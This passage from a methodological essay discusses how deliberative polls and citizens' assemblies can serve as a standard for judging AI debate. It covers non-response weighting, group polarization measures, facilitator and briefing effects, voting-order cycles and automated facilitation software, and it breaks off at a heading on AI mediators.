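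One weakness of the Austrian comparison is that the population figure for attitudes came from a separate survey in 2022, not from the people who ignored the letter. A deliberative poll allows a more direct comparison because its organisers have each respondent's baseline rating before they send the invitations. They can compare the people who came with those who answered the survey but stayed at home. Researchers should publish this comparison for every question they use, and for political interest and trust in government. It still leaves out people who never answered the first survey.

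### Reweighting the results

When a group is too large or too small among the deliberators, a researcher can adjust its weight afterwards. Suppose the population is evenly split between party A and party B, but 60% of the deliberators belong to party A and 40% to party B. After the weekend, 80% of party A's members and 40% of party B's support the monthly payment. Total support among the deliberators is

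0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

Giving each party half the weight, as in the population, changes this to

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

In practice, each answer from party A counts as 0.83 of an answer and each from party B as 1.25.

This correction assumes that each party's members who stayed home would have ended with the same level of support as those who came. If only party B's more open-minded members came, and the party as a whole would have ended at 30%, the correct total would be 55%. Weights also cannot change what happened in the discussions. Party A's members spent the weekend in groups where they were usually the majority, and they might have heard better objections in evenly divided ones.

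Whether absent people would respond like those who attend is hard to test, but some evidence exists on whether different groups respond alike to the same material. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters studies a ballot measure for four or five days and writes a one-page guide for other voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined 13 experiments with more than 10,000 respondents, some of whom read such a guide. Knowledge rose by similar amounts in many groups, though slightly less among racial and ethnic minorities and in some income brackets. This mildly supports weighting by demographic traits. But the guide's readers did not deliberate, and the comparison covers what they learned, not how far they changed their minds.

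Weighting on more traits makes the assumption more plausible but the result less precise, because a few people from rare groups get large weights. In the NORC survey with the 7.7% response rate, the weights and the sampling design reduced the precision of 1,144 answers to that of about 630 from a simple random sample. A poll with 500 participants would lose too much precision if it weighted on every trait that might matter.

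### How far the missing people could change the answer

A researcher can also ask what the deliberators' result implies without any assumption about the people who stayed away. Suppose 20% of those invited attend, and 64% of them end up in favour of the monthly payment. The deliberators who support it make up 0.2 × 64% = 12.8% of everyone invited. If none of the others would have supported it after deliberating, total support would be 12.8%. If all of them would have, it would be 92.8%. In general, when a share *r* attends and a share *p* of those end up in favour, support had everyone deliberated lies between

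*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The range is always as wide as the share of people missing. If 5% attend, which is typical of a good response to an assembly invitation, the range runs from 3.2% to 98.2%.

Although nobody believes the extremes, calculating them shows how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions, and what would have to be true for the majority to disappear. In the example with 20% attendance, the majority for the payment would disappear if everyone deliberated and fewer than 46.5% of the absent people ended up in favour. Readers can then judge whether that is likely.

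Baseline views make it easier to estimate how the absent people would have changed the result. Suppose 20% of the group deliberated and their support rose from 50% to 64%, while the absent 80% started at 45%. If deliberation would have raised the absent people's support by the same 14 points, total support would be 60%. If it would have raised their support by half as much, the total would be 54.4%, and if not at all, 48.8%. Reporting all three totals is more honest than reporting only 60%, because the people who stayed away may also be the ones who seldom change their minds.

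### Matching the judges to the deliberators

The people who give debate verdicts are often a different kind of volunteer. Hewitt and colleagues, who compared chatbot conversations with earlier deliberative polls, recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 53% were women, 46% were 45 or older and 32% were non-white, reasonably close to the population. But someone who regularly fills in surveys at home may differ from someone who will give up a long weekend to discuss politics with strangers. Prolific users may also be more comfortable with chatbots.

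Such differences can make a debate verdict differ from a deliberated view even when the two procedures have the same effect. Suppose a debate and a weekend of deliberation both leave support at 80% in party A and 40% in party B. If 40% of the judges belong to party A and 60% to party B, total support among them is 56%, compared with 64% among the deliberators in the earlier example. The eight-point gap comes entirely from recruitment. A mismatch in the other direction could hide a real difference between the procedures.

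The best source of judges may be volunteers who lost the selection lottery. The Good Council had 1,422 usable registrations for 50 places and 15 alternates, which left 1,357 people who had volunteered for the same event and answered the same questions. Because selection was random, a researcher can make the selected and unselected volunteers comparable by weighting for each person's known chance of selection, *s*. Asking the unselected volunteers to judge a ten-minute debate would cost little. Some will refuse, but most probably won't, since 209 of the 336 unsuccessful volunteers in Brussels answered a later survey.

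A researcher who has to recruit judges online should apply the deliberation's eligibility rules, such as voter registration, and ask both groups the same questions about party, political interest, trust and use of AI. The most important question is the baseline rating of the monthly payment itself. The researcher can then weight both groups to the same population figures and compare judges and deliberators who started with the same opinion. Hewitt and colleagues did something like this when they repeated their comparison within groups defined by party and initial attitude, and the similarity they had found between the two procedures remained.

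Matching makes the comparison between the procedures fair, but it doesn't make either group representative. If both groups are made up of people who enjoy political argument, they may agree with each other and still differ from everyone else.

### Can organisers bring in the people who stay away?

Defenders of deliberation point out that low participation is partly a result of organisers' choices, because many invitations offer little money and no help with practical obstacles. The Good Council paid members €1,200 per weekend, provided childcare and interpreters, and covered the cost of a companion for a disabled member. Its acceptance rate was nearly three times the roughly 5% its organisers could have expected. Austria's official climate assembly, which paid €100 per weekend, had an acceptance rate less than half that of the Good Council.

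This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the Good Council also had worldwide press coverage and the unusual attraction of giving away a fortune. People with only compulsory schooling were still badly underrepresented among the volunteers, but the high response meant that 126 of them were available for 12 places. The organisers could therefore meet that quota easily while balancing eight other traits, including attitude to wealth. In Lisbon, where the assembly's organisers did not use stratified selection, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that white-collar workers and people with more education were overrepresented among the participants themselves.

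Pay may also attract people whom demographic quotas tend to miss. In Haselmayer's survey of volunteers, money mattered more to those who were less interested in politics or less knowledgeable about the subject, as well as to the unemployed. An American experiment described by Kübler and Rochat found that offering $25 made people more willing to attend a hypothetical session, while the session's length made no difference. Kübler and Rochat's own experiment, with 2,710 Swiss citizens, suggests a cheaper method. Emphasising the community side of an assembly made people say they were more likely to come, especially if they were politically disengaged. Both experiments measured intentions, though, and the gap between Irish survey answers and real acceptance rates is a reason to give these results less weight.

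Repeated contact has worked well in survey research. NORC follows up its letters and phone calls with visits, which helps explain how it recruits about a third of the people it approaches. A weekend of deliberation is a much bigger commitment than joining a survey panel, so its recruitment rate will probably be lower.

Visiting everyone who declined would be too expensive, but a researcher could take a random sample of them and offer more money, childcare and a visit. Suppose half of this sample attends a second weekend, and 54% of those who come end up in favour of the monthly payment. They represent 40% of everyone originally invited. Ignoring sampling error, the possible range for total support shrinks from 12.8%–92.8% to 34.4%–74.4%. This still doesn't settle whether a majority would support the payment, but the researcher could compare reluctant participants with eager ones, which is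 the best available clue about the people who refused twice.

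## Composing the groups and testing for polarization

Once people have agreed to come, the organiser decides who sits with whom. If a deliberative poll on the monthly payment puts eight mild supporters at one table, they may all be strong supporters an hour later without having heard a good objection. This is group polarization, in which discussion moves a group's average view further toward the side it already favoured. In the news, polarization usually means that two parties are drifting apart, which can happen when each party's members talk mainly to one another. If the deliberators have polarized, a debate verdict may differ from their view because the judges heard both sides and the deliberators did not.

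### Why discussion can make a group more extreme

Social psychologists usually give two explanations for polarization, both of which have "stood the test of time" according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*. One is that a like-minded group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose six supporters of the payment each know two arguments for it and one against. If their arguments for it are all different but their argument against it is the same, a full discussion will leave everyone knowing twelve arguments for the payment and one against. Growing more enthusiastic is a reasonable response to what they have heard, but the problem is that the selection of arguments was one-sided.

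The other explanation, known as social comparison, is that people want to fit in. A woman who rates the payment 7 out of 10 may think of herself as one of its stronger supporters. When she learns that the others at her table rate it 8 or 9, she moves to 9, even if she has heard no new argument.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether both explanations are necessary. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough, against critics who think arguments mainly assist shifts motivated by comparison. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments that tested the explanations against each other by putting two opposed camps in the same group. Comparison should widen the gap between the camps, while arguments should narrow it because each camp would hear points it had been missing. Among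 455 undergraduates, the gap narrowed greatly. Ordinary polarization also occurred, but the effect was much smaller. The gap narrowed most on less popular topics, presumably because people hadn't already heard the other side's arguments.

Repetition may also contribute to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their attitude repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members picked up and repeated one another's arguments. Structured individual reflection could have the same problem. A person who writes down her view of the payment every week for a month might become more extreme without meeting anyone, although Brauer and colleagues studied group discussions, not solitary writing.

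### Like-minded groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports the best-known political example. The study brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The participants met in ten like-minded groups, each drawn from a single city, and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They had 15 minutes for each issue and instructions to seek a consensus.

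In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. The gap between the two cities' average answers grew from 4.59 to 6.24 points on a ten-point scale. Within the groups, the median spread of opinion fell from 1.17 to 0.69.

Members of the Boulder groups agreed with one another more after the discussion than before, while the groups in Colorado Springs converged on the opposite answer. A researcher who had used only the Boulder groups as a reference standard could easily have mistaken their agreement for convergence on a well-considered answer. The experiment also suggests that Fishkin and Ackerman's proposed Deliberation Day might leave the country more divided if people spent the holiday talking to their neighbours.

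### Three measures

To find out whether deliberative polls have the same problem, Luskin and colleagues measured three ways in which a group can affect its members. Let *Ā*₁ and *Ā*₂ be the group's average attitude before and after the discussion, on their scale from 0 (opposition) to 1 (support), and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard deviations of its members' attitudes. Then

homogenization: *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂

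polarization: *P* = (*Ā*₂ − *Ā*₁) × *S*

domination: *D* = (*Ā*₂ − *Ā*₁) × *R*

*H* is positive if the members' views have become more alike. *S* is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below, so *P* is positive if the average moved toward the nearer end of the scale. *R* is 1 if the socially advantaged members started with a higher average than the whole group and −1 if they started with a lower one, so *D* is positive if the group moved toward the advantaged members' initial view. Luskin and colleagues count men, people with above-median education and people with above-median income as advantaged. Their "domination" describes only how attitudes changed, so it doesn't show who did most of the talking.

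Here is an invented group of five discussing the monthly payment.

| Member | Degree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Omar | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lena | No | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Tom | No | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grace | No | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.09, so *H* is 0.11. The average started above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so *P* is 0.1. The two graduates started with an average of 0.4, below the group's 0.6, so *R* is −1 and *D* is −0.1. The group has homogenized and polarized, but it has moved away from its better-educated members.

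A group can have a negative *P*, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation, and still become more extreme. For example, a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 has a *P* of −0.5 because it moved away from the end of the scale it started nearer to, but it finishes much closer to the other end than it was to either end at the start.

### What happened in 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues calculated these measures for 21 deliberative polls, 11 of them in the United States and five in Britain. The data contain 2,601 group-issue pairs, each of which is one small group discussing one issue.

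| Measure | Average | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

All of these effects are tiny. An average *P* of −0.022 is slightly smaller than the change in a group of 20 if five members lower their rating by 0.1 and nobody else moves. In Colorado, the gap between the cities grew by 1.65 points. Colorado Springs moved further than Boulder, but their average shift was about 0.8 points, or 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups in the deliberative polls moved about a quarter as far on average, and in the opposite direction.

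This is true even though, on average, a participant's attitude changed by 0.203, or about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Advantaged and disadvantaged members also influenced each other. Less-educated members moved 0.023 toward the initial view of the better educated, who moved 0.057 toward the less-educated members' initial view.

Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would have produced all three effects regularly, and conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, is one of the four authors, so he had an interest in a favourable result. But Sunstein (2000), one of his critics, had already accepted the main finding. Sunstein, who warned that discussion drives like-minded groups to extremes, wrote that Fishkin's groups do not polarize, "at least not systematically", and attributed this to the setting and the materials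 participants receive.

A more serious weakness is that these figures have no comparison group of people who answered the survey twice without deliberating. Survey answers are partly random. If a table's average starts at 0.53 because a few members happened to tick a high number that day, it will probably be lower the next time, even without any discussion. That drop would count as moderation and could account for some of the −0.022. It could also hide a small amount of real polarization.

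The averages are also a poor guide to any one group, since 45.4% of the group-issue pairs moved toward the nearer extreme. In a poll with only six or eight groups, an unusually large share could move that way by chance.

### Does it matter who else is at the table?

If organizers seat people at random, some tables will lean further to one side than others, and researchers can test whether the lean affects people's final opinions. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarizes three randomized experiments that ran this test. A group's opinions influenced its members' opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two. Neither the size of the group nor telling it how each member had answered the survey affected people's opinions.

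A much larger event on 26 June 2010 had a different result. The organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people to town halls in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. It randomly assigned them to tables of about ten, each with balanced reading material and a moderator who stayed out of the argument. Surveys before and after the event asked about six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting defence spending. People tended to move toward the political leaning of the others at their table, and the effect was large. Tablemates' views on particular proposals also moved together in ways that their left-right leanings didn't explain.

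This still wasn't group polarization of the Colorado kind, because liberals, moderates and conservatives all responded to their table by similar amounts. If like-minded people had been driving one another to extremes, conservatives at conservative tables should have moved further right than anyone else there. People who found the discussion informative were also more likely to move against their own side, with liberals becoming more willing to cut spending programmes and conservatives more willing to tax the rich.

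The difference from the earlier experiments may be due to size, since 339 tables can reveal an effect that a smaller experiment would miss. The AmericaSpeaks result is only partly reassuring for a reference standard. If Maria's view of the payment after a weekend depends on whether she sat with liberals or conservatives, her deliberated view is partly due to chance. Averaging over many randomly seated tables removes most of this problem for the public claim, but it doesn't help with the individual claim, because Maria sits at only one table.

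### Opinion mixing

The average and spread of a group's opinions can stay the same even when its members exchange opinions. *Beyond Polarization* therefore measures whether deliberation changes people's order from strongest opponent to strongest supporter. It uses Kendall's *τ*, which is the number of pairs of people who keep their order minus the number who reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs.

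Suppose three people rate the monthly payment 2, 5 and 8. If their ratings become 4, 6 and 7, all three pairs keep their order and *τ* is 1. If they become 6, 4 and 7, the first two people swap order and the other two pairs keep theirs, so *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The final ratings are the same three numbers in both cases, so *H* and *P* are the same. But in the first case, the opponent and the supporter have both moved toward the middle. In the second, the opponent has become a supporter and the undecided person has become a mild opponent.

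The data come from two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants. Control groups answered the same surveys without deliberating.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median *τ* | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
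| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberation reordered people's opinions more than answering the questions twice did, on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. *Beyond Polarization* interprets this as a sign that people were reconsidering their views and not merely moving together.

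In the control groups, *τ* was only about 0.3 or 0.4, so most of the reordering happened without any deliberation. Their opinions also became less spread out on nearly every question. Some of the slight homogenization in the 21 earlier polls may therefore come from taking a survey twice.

A low *τ* is also ambiguous. Suppose someone at 6 joins a hostile group and falls to 3, while someone at 4 joins an enthusiastic group and rises to 7. Their order has reversed, which lowers *τ* for the whole sample, but both may just have gone along with their group. Calculating *τ* separately within each group would help distinguish this from real reconsideration.

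A third poll in *Beyond Polarization* gives some evidence about what happens inside the groups. It took place in 2021 with 38 American post-secondary institutions and 617 participants, and the monthly payment was one of its topics. An AI model rated 6,232 statements from the discussions as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). If one group's statements averaged 1.5 and another's averaged 1, the first group's average opinion would be expected to shift about 0.8 points further toward support, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who said nothing about a proposal also tended to move toward the views they heard, though somewhat less.

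The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions better. However, speakers scored higher on justification if they gave "examples or anecdotes", and a moving anecdote about one family may persuade people more than it should. The link was not stronger where speakers raised new ideas. This is some evidence against the theory that people polarize because they hear arguments they didn't know, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule the theory out. The poll also had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them.

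### Why the findings are compatible

The Colorado groups differed from those in deliberative polls in at least three ways that could explain the results. Their members were like-minded, they had no balanced briefing or panel of experts, and they had to look for a consensus. Like-minded people have fewer opposing arguments to share, and without a briefing nobody supplies the missing ones. Having to seek agreement encourages people to give way. Deliberative polls are designed to avoid all three conditions, and their organisers also discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion.

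Time is a less convincing explanation because the Colorado groups had 15 minutes per issue, while America in One Room had only about 19 minutes of scheduled discussion and expert questions per proposal.

The Colorado experiment and the polls differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Experiments that change only one or two features are more useful, and they suggest that like-minded groups don't always polarize. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) randomly assigned Finns to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration under deliberative rules. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in groups where everyone shared those attitudes, and participants learned about as much in both kinds of group. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between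 themselves and a local refugee organisation. The experiment varied whether groups were like-minded and whether they had to be unanimous. Deliberation consistently moved the allocations toward benchmarks of fairness.

Both of these experiments concerned immigrants or refugees. People may feel uncomfortable defending a harsh or selfish position aloud, even among those who agree with them, so the results may not carry over to taxes or cash payments. *Beyond Polarization* cites a review of eighty papers in which about half reported that deliberation increased polarization and about half that it reduced it, though their definitions of polarization varied. A researcher therefore can't assume that new groups will behave like those in the 21 deliberative polls just because the organisers call the event deliberation.

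### Why a group that doesn't polarize can still be wrong

None of the three formulas contains *A*∗, the attitude a person would hold after full consideration. The invented group moved from 0.6 to 0.7. If its members' full-consideration attitudes average 0.8, the polarization halved the group's error, from 0.2 to 0.1. If they average 0.5, it doubled the error, from 0.1 to 0.2. A group that stays at 0.6 has a *P* of zero in either case, even though its error is 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

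Luskin and colleagues theorize that everyday life distorts opinions in two directions. Like-minded friends and selective news push people toward the extremes, while inattention and ignorance leave many others near the middle. Careful discussion should partly undo whichever distortion a group arrived with. They assume the two distortions are about equally strong overall, so they expect good deliberation to polarize groups about half the time and regard averages near zero as a good sign.

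The assumption may be reasonable across 139 issues, but it could easily fail for a single one. Many Americans have never thought much about the monthly payment. If that is why their ratings are near the middle, learning about the payment should move many groups away from it, and a *P* of zero might mean that participants learned very little over the weekend.

Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, make a related objection to treating polarization as suspicious and moderation as desirable. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, the participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate did not differ in their socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles. This is evidence against the idea that people who polarize are less thoughtful, but it doesn't show that either set of participants reached the right view.

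A mixed group can also share a false belief that none of its members can correct. Tests for polarization can give a researcher reasons to distrust a deliberated view, but passing them is only weak evidence that the view is correct.

### Checks to run on a new set of groups

The organiser should plan the seating first, because random assignment can produce one-sided tables. If half the participants support the payment, about 7% of random tables of eight will have at least seven members on the same side. If 70% support it, about a quarter of the tables will have seven or eight supporters. The organiser can avoid this by using the baseline survey to divide supporters and opponents evenly among the tables. With 70% support, each table of ten would have seven supporters and three opponents, so no opponent would be alone.

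Some variation between tables is useful, however, because it allows a researcher to estimate how much the seating mattered. Let *T* be the average baseline attitude of the other people at a participant's table. The researcher fits

*A*₂ = *a* + *b A*₁ + *c T*

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the participant's own attitudes before and after. With random seating, *c* estimates the effect of the tablemates. If *c* is 0.25, a person whose tablemates averaged 0.7 would finish 0.05 higher than a similar person whose tablemates averaged 0.5. This could be because she heard better arguments for the payment or because she wanted to fit in, but it means in either case that her answer depended on a draw. A researcher who wants a precise estimate could make a few tables deliberately lopsided, at the cost of giving those participants a worse discussion.

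The researcher should next calculate *H*, *P* and *D* for every table and compare them with the control group. People in the control group never met, but the researcher can sort them at random into imaginary tables of the same size and calculate the same measures. Suppose the average *P* is −0.02 for the real tables and −0.03 for the imaginary ones. The participants seem to have moderated, but they moderated less than people who only filled in a survey twice, so the discussion itself pushed them slightly outward. The researcher should make the same comparison for *τ*, both within tables and across the whole sample.

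Tables also affect the margin of error. People who have talked to one another all weekend no longer give independent answers. If each table has *m* members and the correlation between their final views is *r*, the sample is worth only as much as one smaller by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) *r*

With 13 people per table and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 1.6. The 523 participants in America in One Room would then give about as much precision as 327 independent participants, and the margin of error on a percentage would rise from about 4.3 to 5.4 percentage points.

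The researcher should decide what would count as a failure before seeing any debate verdicts. Otherwise, they will be tempted to blame polarization when the deliberators disagree with the judges and to overlook it when they agree. One rule could be to repeat the comparison using only the tables whose baseline average was within 0.1 of the whole sample's. If the judges match the deliberators overall but not at these balanced tables, the match came from the lopsided tables.

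## Facilitators, briefing materials and the final vote

The people who run a deliberation can influence its result even when every table has a fair mix of opinions. Suppose support for the monthly payment rises by ten points over a weekend. The arguments for it may have been good, or the facilitators may have nodded whenever someone praised it, the briefing may have left out its cost, or the participants may have had to vote by raising their hands in front of people they had come to like. Comparing the participants with a control group wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the control group had no facilitator, briefing or show of hands.

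### Facilitators with an opinion

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when a facilitator takes sides. In 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale held binding votes on their own coursework, without knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly divided them into 24 groups, each with a graduate student as moderator. The groups discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. Every moderator read out three short statements at set times. The statements were neutral in some groups, while in others they favored one of the two options and the moderator nodded at students who agreed and shook their head at those who didn't.

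With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for a long final paper over three short ones. A moderator who argued for the long paper raised its share by about 20 percentage points. In the vote on exams, a moderator who argued against the popular option reduced its support by about 20 points. Moderators who backed the popular options had smaller effects because few students were left to persuade.

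The margins of error are probably too narrow. Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 votes as independent, although students in the same group heard the same moderator and the same discussion. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample would be 1.7 times smaller, and the effect on the writing vote would fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. Their estimate that accounts for students' initial preferences would still be significant. The moderators also gave reasons along with their endorsement, so it is unclear how much of the effect was a distortion. A student who changed her vote may have deferred to the graduate student moderating her group or heard a good argument that nobody else had made.

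Outside the classroom, the evidence is mixed. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where local officials and civil society leaders ran the groups. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between these leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the results. The leaders may have persuaded people, or people may have kept quiet about views their leader disliked. In some consultations, leaders can also misreport what their group concluded.

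The Tanzanian deliberation on natural gas showed almost no persuasion of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned participants to 25 groups and recorded the facilitators' own views beforehand. When a facilitator was one standard deviation more favourable to a policy, participants were only 0.023 standard deviations more favourable afterwards, with a standard error of 0.026. Even at the top of the margin of error, the effect would be below 0.08. By comparison, information and deliberation together reduced support for cash payments by 0.29. The Tanzanian facilitators were told to stay passive, groups did not have to reach agreement, and participants gave their final answers individually by phone, weeks later. Any of these precautions might explain the difference from São Tomé.

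### Turn-taking and opening statements

A facilitator with no opinion still decides who speaks and for how long. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a strict rule, under which students spoke for a minute at a time and everyone had a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. The rule raised the vote for the less popular writing option by 17 points, almost as much as a partisan moderator did, but had no clear effect on the exam vote. A rule that seems neutral can therefore change the result, though giving the minority a proper hearing is arguably one purpose of deliberation.

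Critics expect educated and confident people to dominate discussions that lack good facilitation. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) looked for this in five American deliberative polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Four of the polls were online, where participants queued to speak and moderators could mute them. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke. In discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13. Groups moved toward the men's average opinion 51.5% of the time and toward the college graduates' 54.2% of the time, both close to chance. People who talked more did not have more influence on the others' opinions.

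These results agree with the low levels of domination that Luskin and colleagues found. But every group had a moderator, so the results can't show that moderation was the reason. Siu also helps run the Stanford centre that organises deliberative polls.

An experiment in Finland compared groups with and without facilitation. In November 2014, more than 200 people discussed the position of the Swedish language in the country, in like-minded groups of six to eight. *Fostering critical citizens through deliberation?* explains that half the groups had discussion rules and a facilitator. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports that groups without rules polarized, while groups with deliberative norms did not. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) describe the same pattern in *Samtal om svenskan*. Because the same groups had both the rules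 and the facilitator, the experiment can't show whether the rules alone would have prevented polarization. The earlier Finnish experiment in which like-minded groups became more tolerant of immigrants also used both.

The way a discussion opens may matter too. For *Small Differences that Matter* (2014), Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville ran discussions in Geneva about whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some participants had to take a position at the outset, some did not, and some reflected first. Opinions changed most when nobody had to take a position, but in that format people learned nothing measurable, the deliberation was poor, and the group had the most influence on its members. A larger change in opinion therefore does not necessarily mean better deliberation.

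### The briefing and the experts

One economist could tell participants that the monthly payment costs $3 trillion a year. Another could subtract what higher taxes would take back from people who don't need the payment, and give a much lower figure. Both figures could be correct, but participants who hear only one may reach a different conclusion from those who hear only the other.

One safeguard is to have opposing sides approve the material. The Tanzanian researchers had the script of their documentary about the gas discovery approved by a panel that included industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties. This can catch a slant that either side would object to, but it can't catch a missing argument that neither side makes, or a mistake that both sides believe, such as a bad forecast of how many people would stop working.

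There is much less evidence on the choice of experts. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, finds this surprising because citizens' assemblies usually include expert hearings. Experts differ in charisma and communication skills as well as in their views, and participants may use whatever supports the opinion they arrived with. Some researchers recommend small-group discussion before and after each hearing, so that people examine the evidence instead of deferring to the expert. Others warn that question-and-answer sessions can favour whoever argues best. Critics worry that AI debate does the same, so a deliberative poll that relies on these sessions may share the weakness it is meant to reveal in AI debate.

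An organiser with enough participants could measure the panel's effect by preparing two balanced panels and randomly assigning half the tables to each. Suppose the tables that hear one panel finish at 5.0 on the monthly payment and those that hear the other finish at 5.8. The choice of panel then seems to shift the result by 0.8 points, and if the debate judges finish within that range, the researcher has little reason to call them wrong.

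### The options and the final vote

The options on the ballot can also change the result. In Tanzania, both before and after deliberation, support for handing out the gas revenue was highest when the proposal targeted the needy or put the money into individual savings accounts. If a deliberative poll covered a payment to poor adults and a debate covered a payment to everyone, the two results would differ for this reason alone.

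When a group votes on several options in turn, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Suppose a citizens' assembly has three equally large camps.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | $1,000 | $500 | Nothing |
| Moderates | $500 | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Sceptics | Nothing | $1,000 | $500 |

The sceptics like $500 least because they think it would cost a great deal without letting anyone leave a bad job. Two of the three camps prefer $1,000 to $500, two prefer $500 to paying nothing, and two prefer paying nothing to $1,000. If the chair first puts $1,000 against $500, $1,000 wins but then loses to paying nothing. If the chair first puts $500 against paying nothing, $500 wins but then loses to $1,000. A chair who knew the members' preferences could get any of the three results.

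Spada and Vreeland cite research in which deliberation made preferences more orderly, which should make such cycles rarer. But they report that one of them saw moderators of a budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, set the agenda strategically. When a survey asks each person to rate every option separately, the chair has no order of votes to choose.

The decision rule affects who has influence during the discussion. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) describes a study by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker that compared how long women and men talked. Women were much less disadvantaged when they were a large majority in a group that decided by majority vote, or a small minority in a group that had to be unanimous. This is probably because a majority can ignore a few women and outvote them, but a group that needs everyone's agreement has to listen to them. An organiser therefore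 needs to know who will be in each group to choose the fairest rule.

Dropping the requirement for consensus may not stop people from seeking it. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, groups that divided money between themselves and a refugee organisation either had to agree unanimously or took the median of their members' choices. *Deliberation in group decisions* reports that groups in an experiment with the same two rules tended to converge on unanimous decisions under both. Discussion made the groups' choices less extreme, but the effect did not last when people went back to deciding individually, so the group's decision was a poor guide to what its members would do alone. The discussion may not have convinced them, or they may have been convinced but felt tempted again to keep the money once they were on their own.

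A private final survey is therefore a better standard than a group decision, because it stops facilitators from misreporting the result and gives participants less reason to hide their views. But if a facilitator has already talked Maria out of supporting the payment, she will sincerely oppose it in the survey too.

### Automated facilitators

Software can already run a group discussion. A 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy, part of the America in One Room series, placed 962 people in 104 online groups without human moderators. Stanford's platform gave each speaker 45 seconds, managed the queue, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also prompted each group to decide whether they had covered the arguments on a proposal.

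Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, so people evidently don't need a human facilitator to change their minds. They also rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human facilitators. These ratings are weak evidence that both kinds of facilitation lead to the same conclusions, because people can enjoy a discussion that misleads them. A better test would randomly assign groups in the same poll to a human facilitator or the platform and compare how their opinions change.

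Using the same software everywhere removes differences between facilitators, but any bias it has will affect every group. If the software tended to call on supporters of the payment last, it would do so at all 104 tables. The groups' results might then agree closely, and the researcher could mistake this agreement for reliability.

### AI mediators that write the group's conclusion

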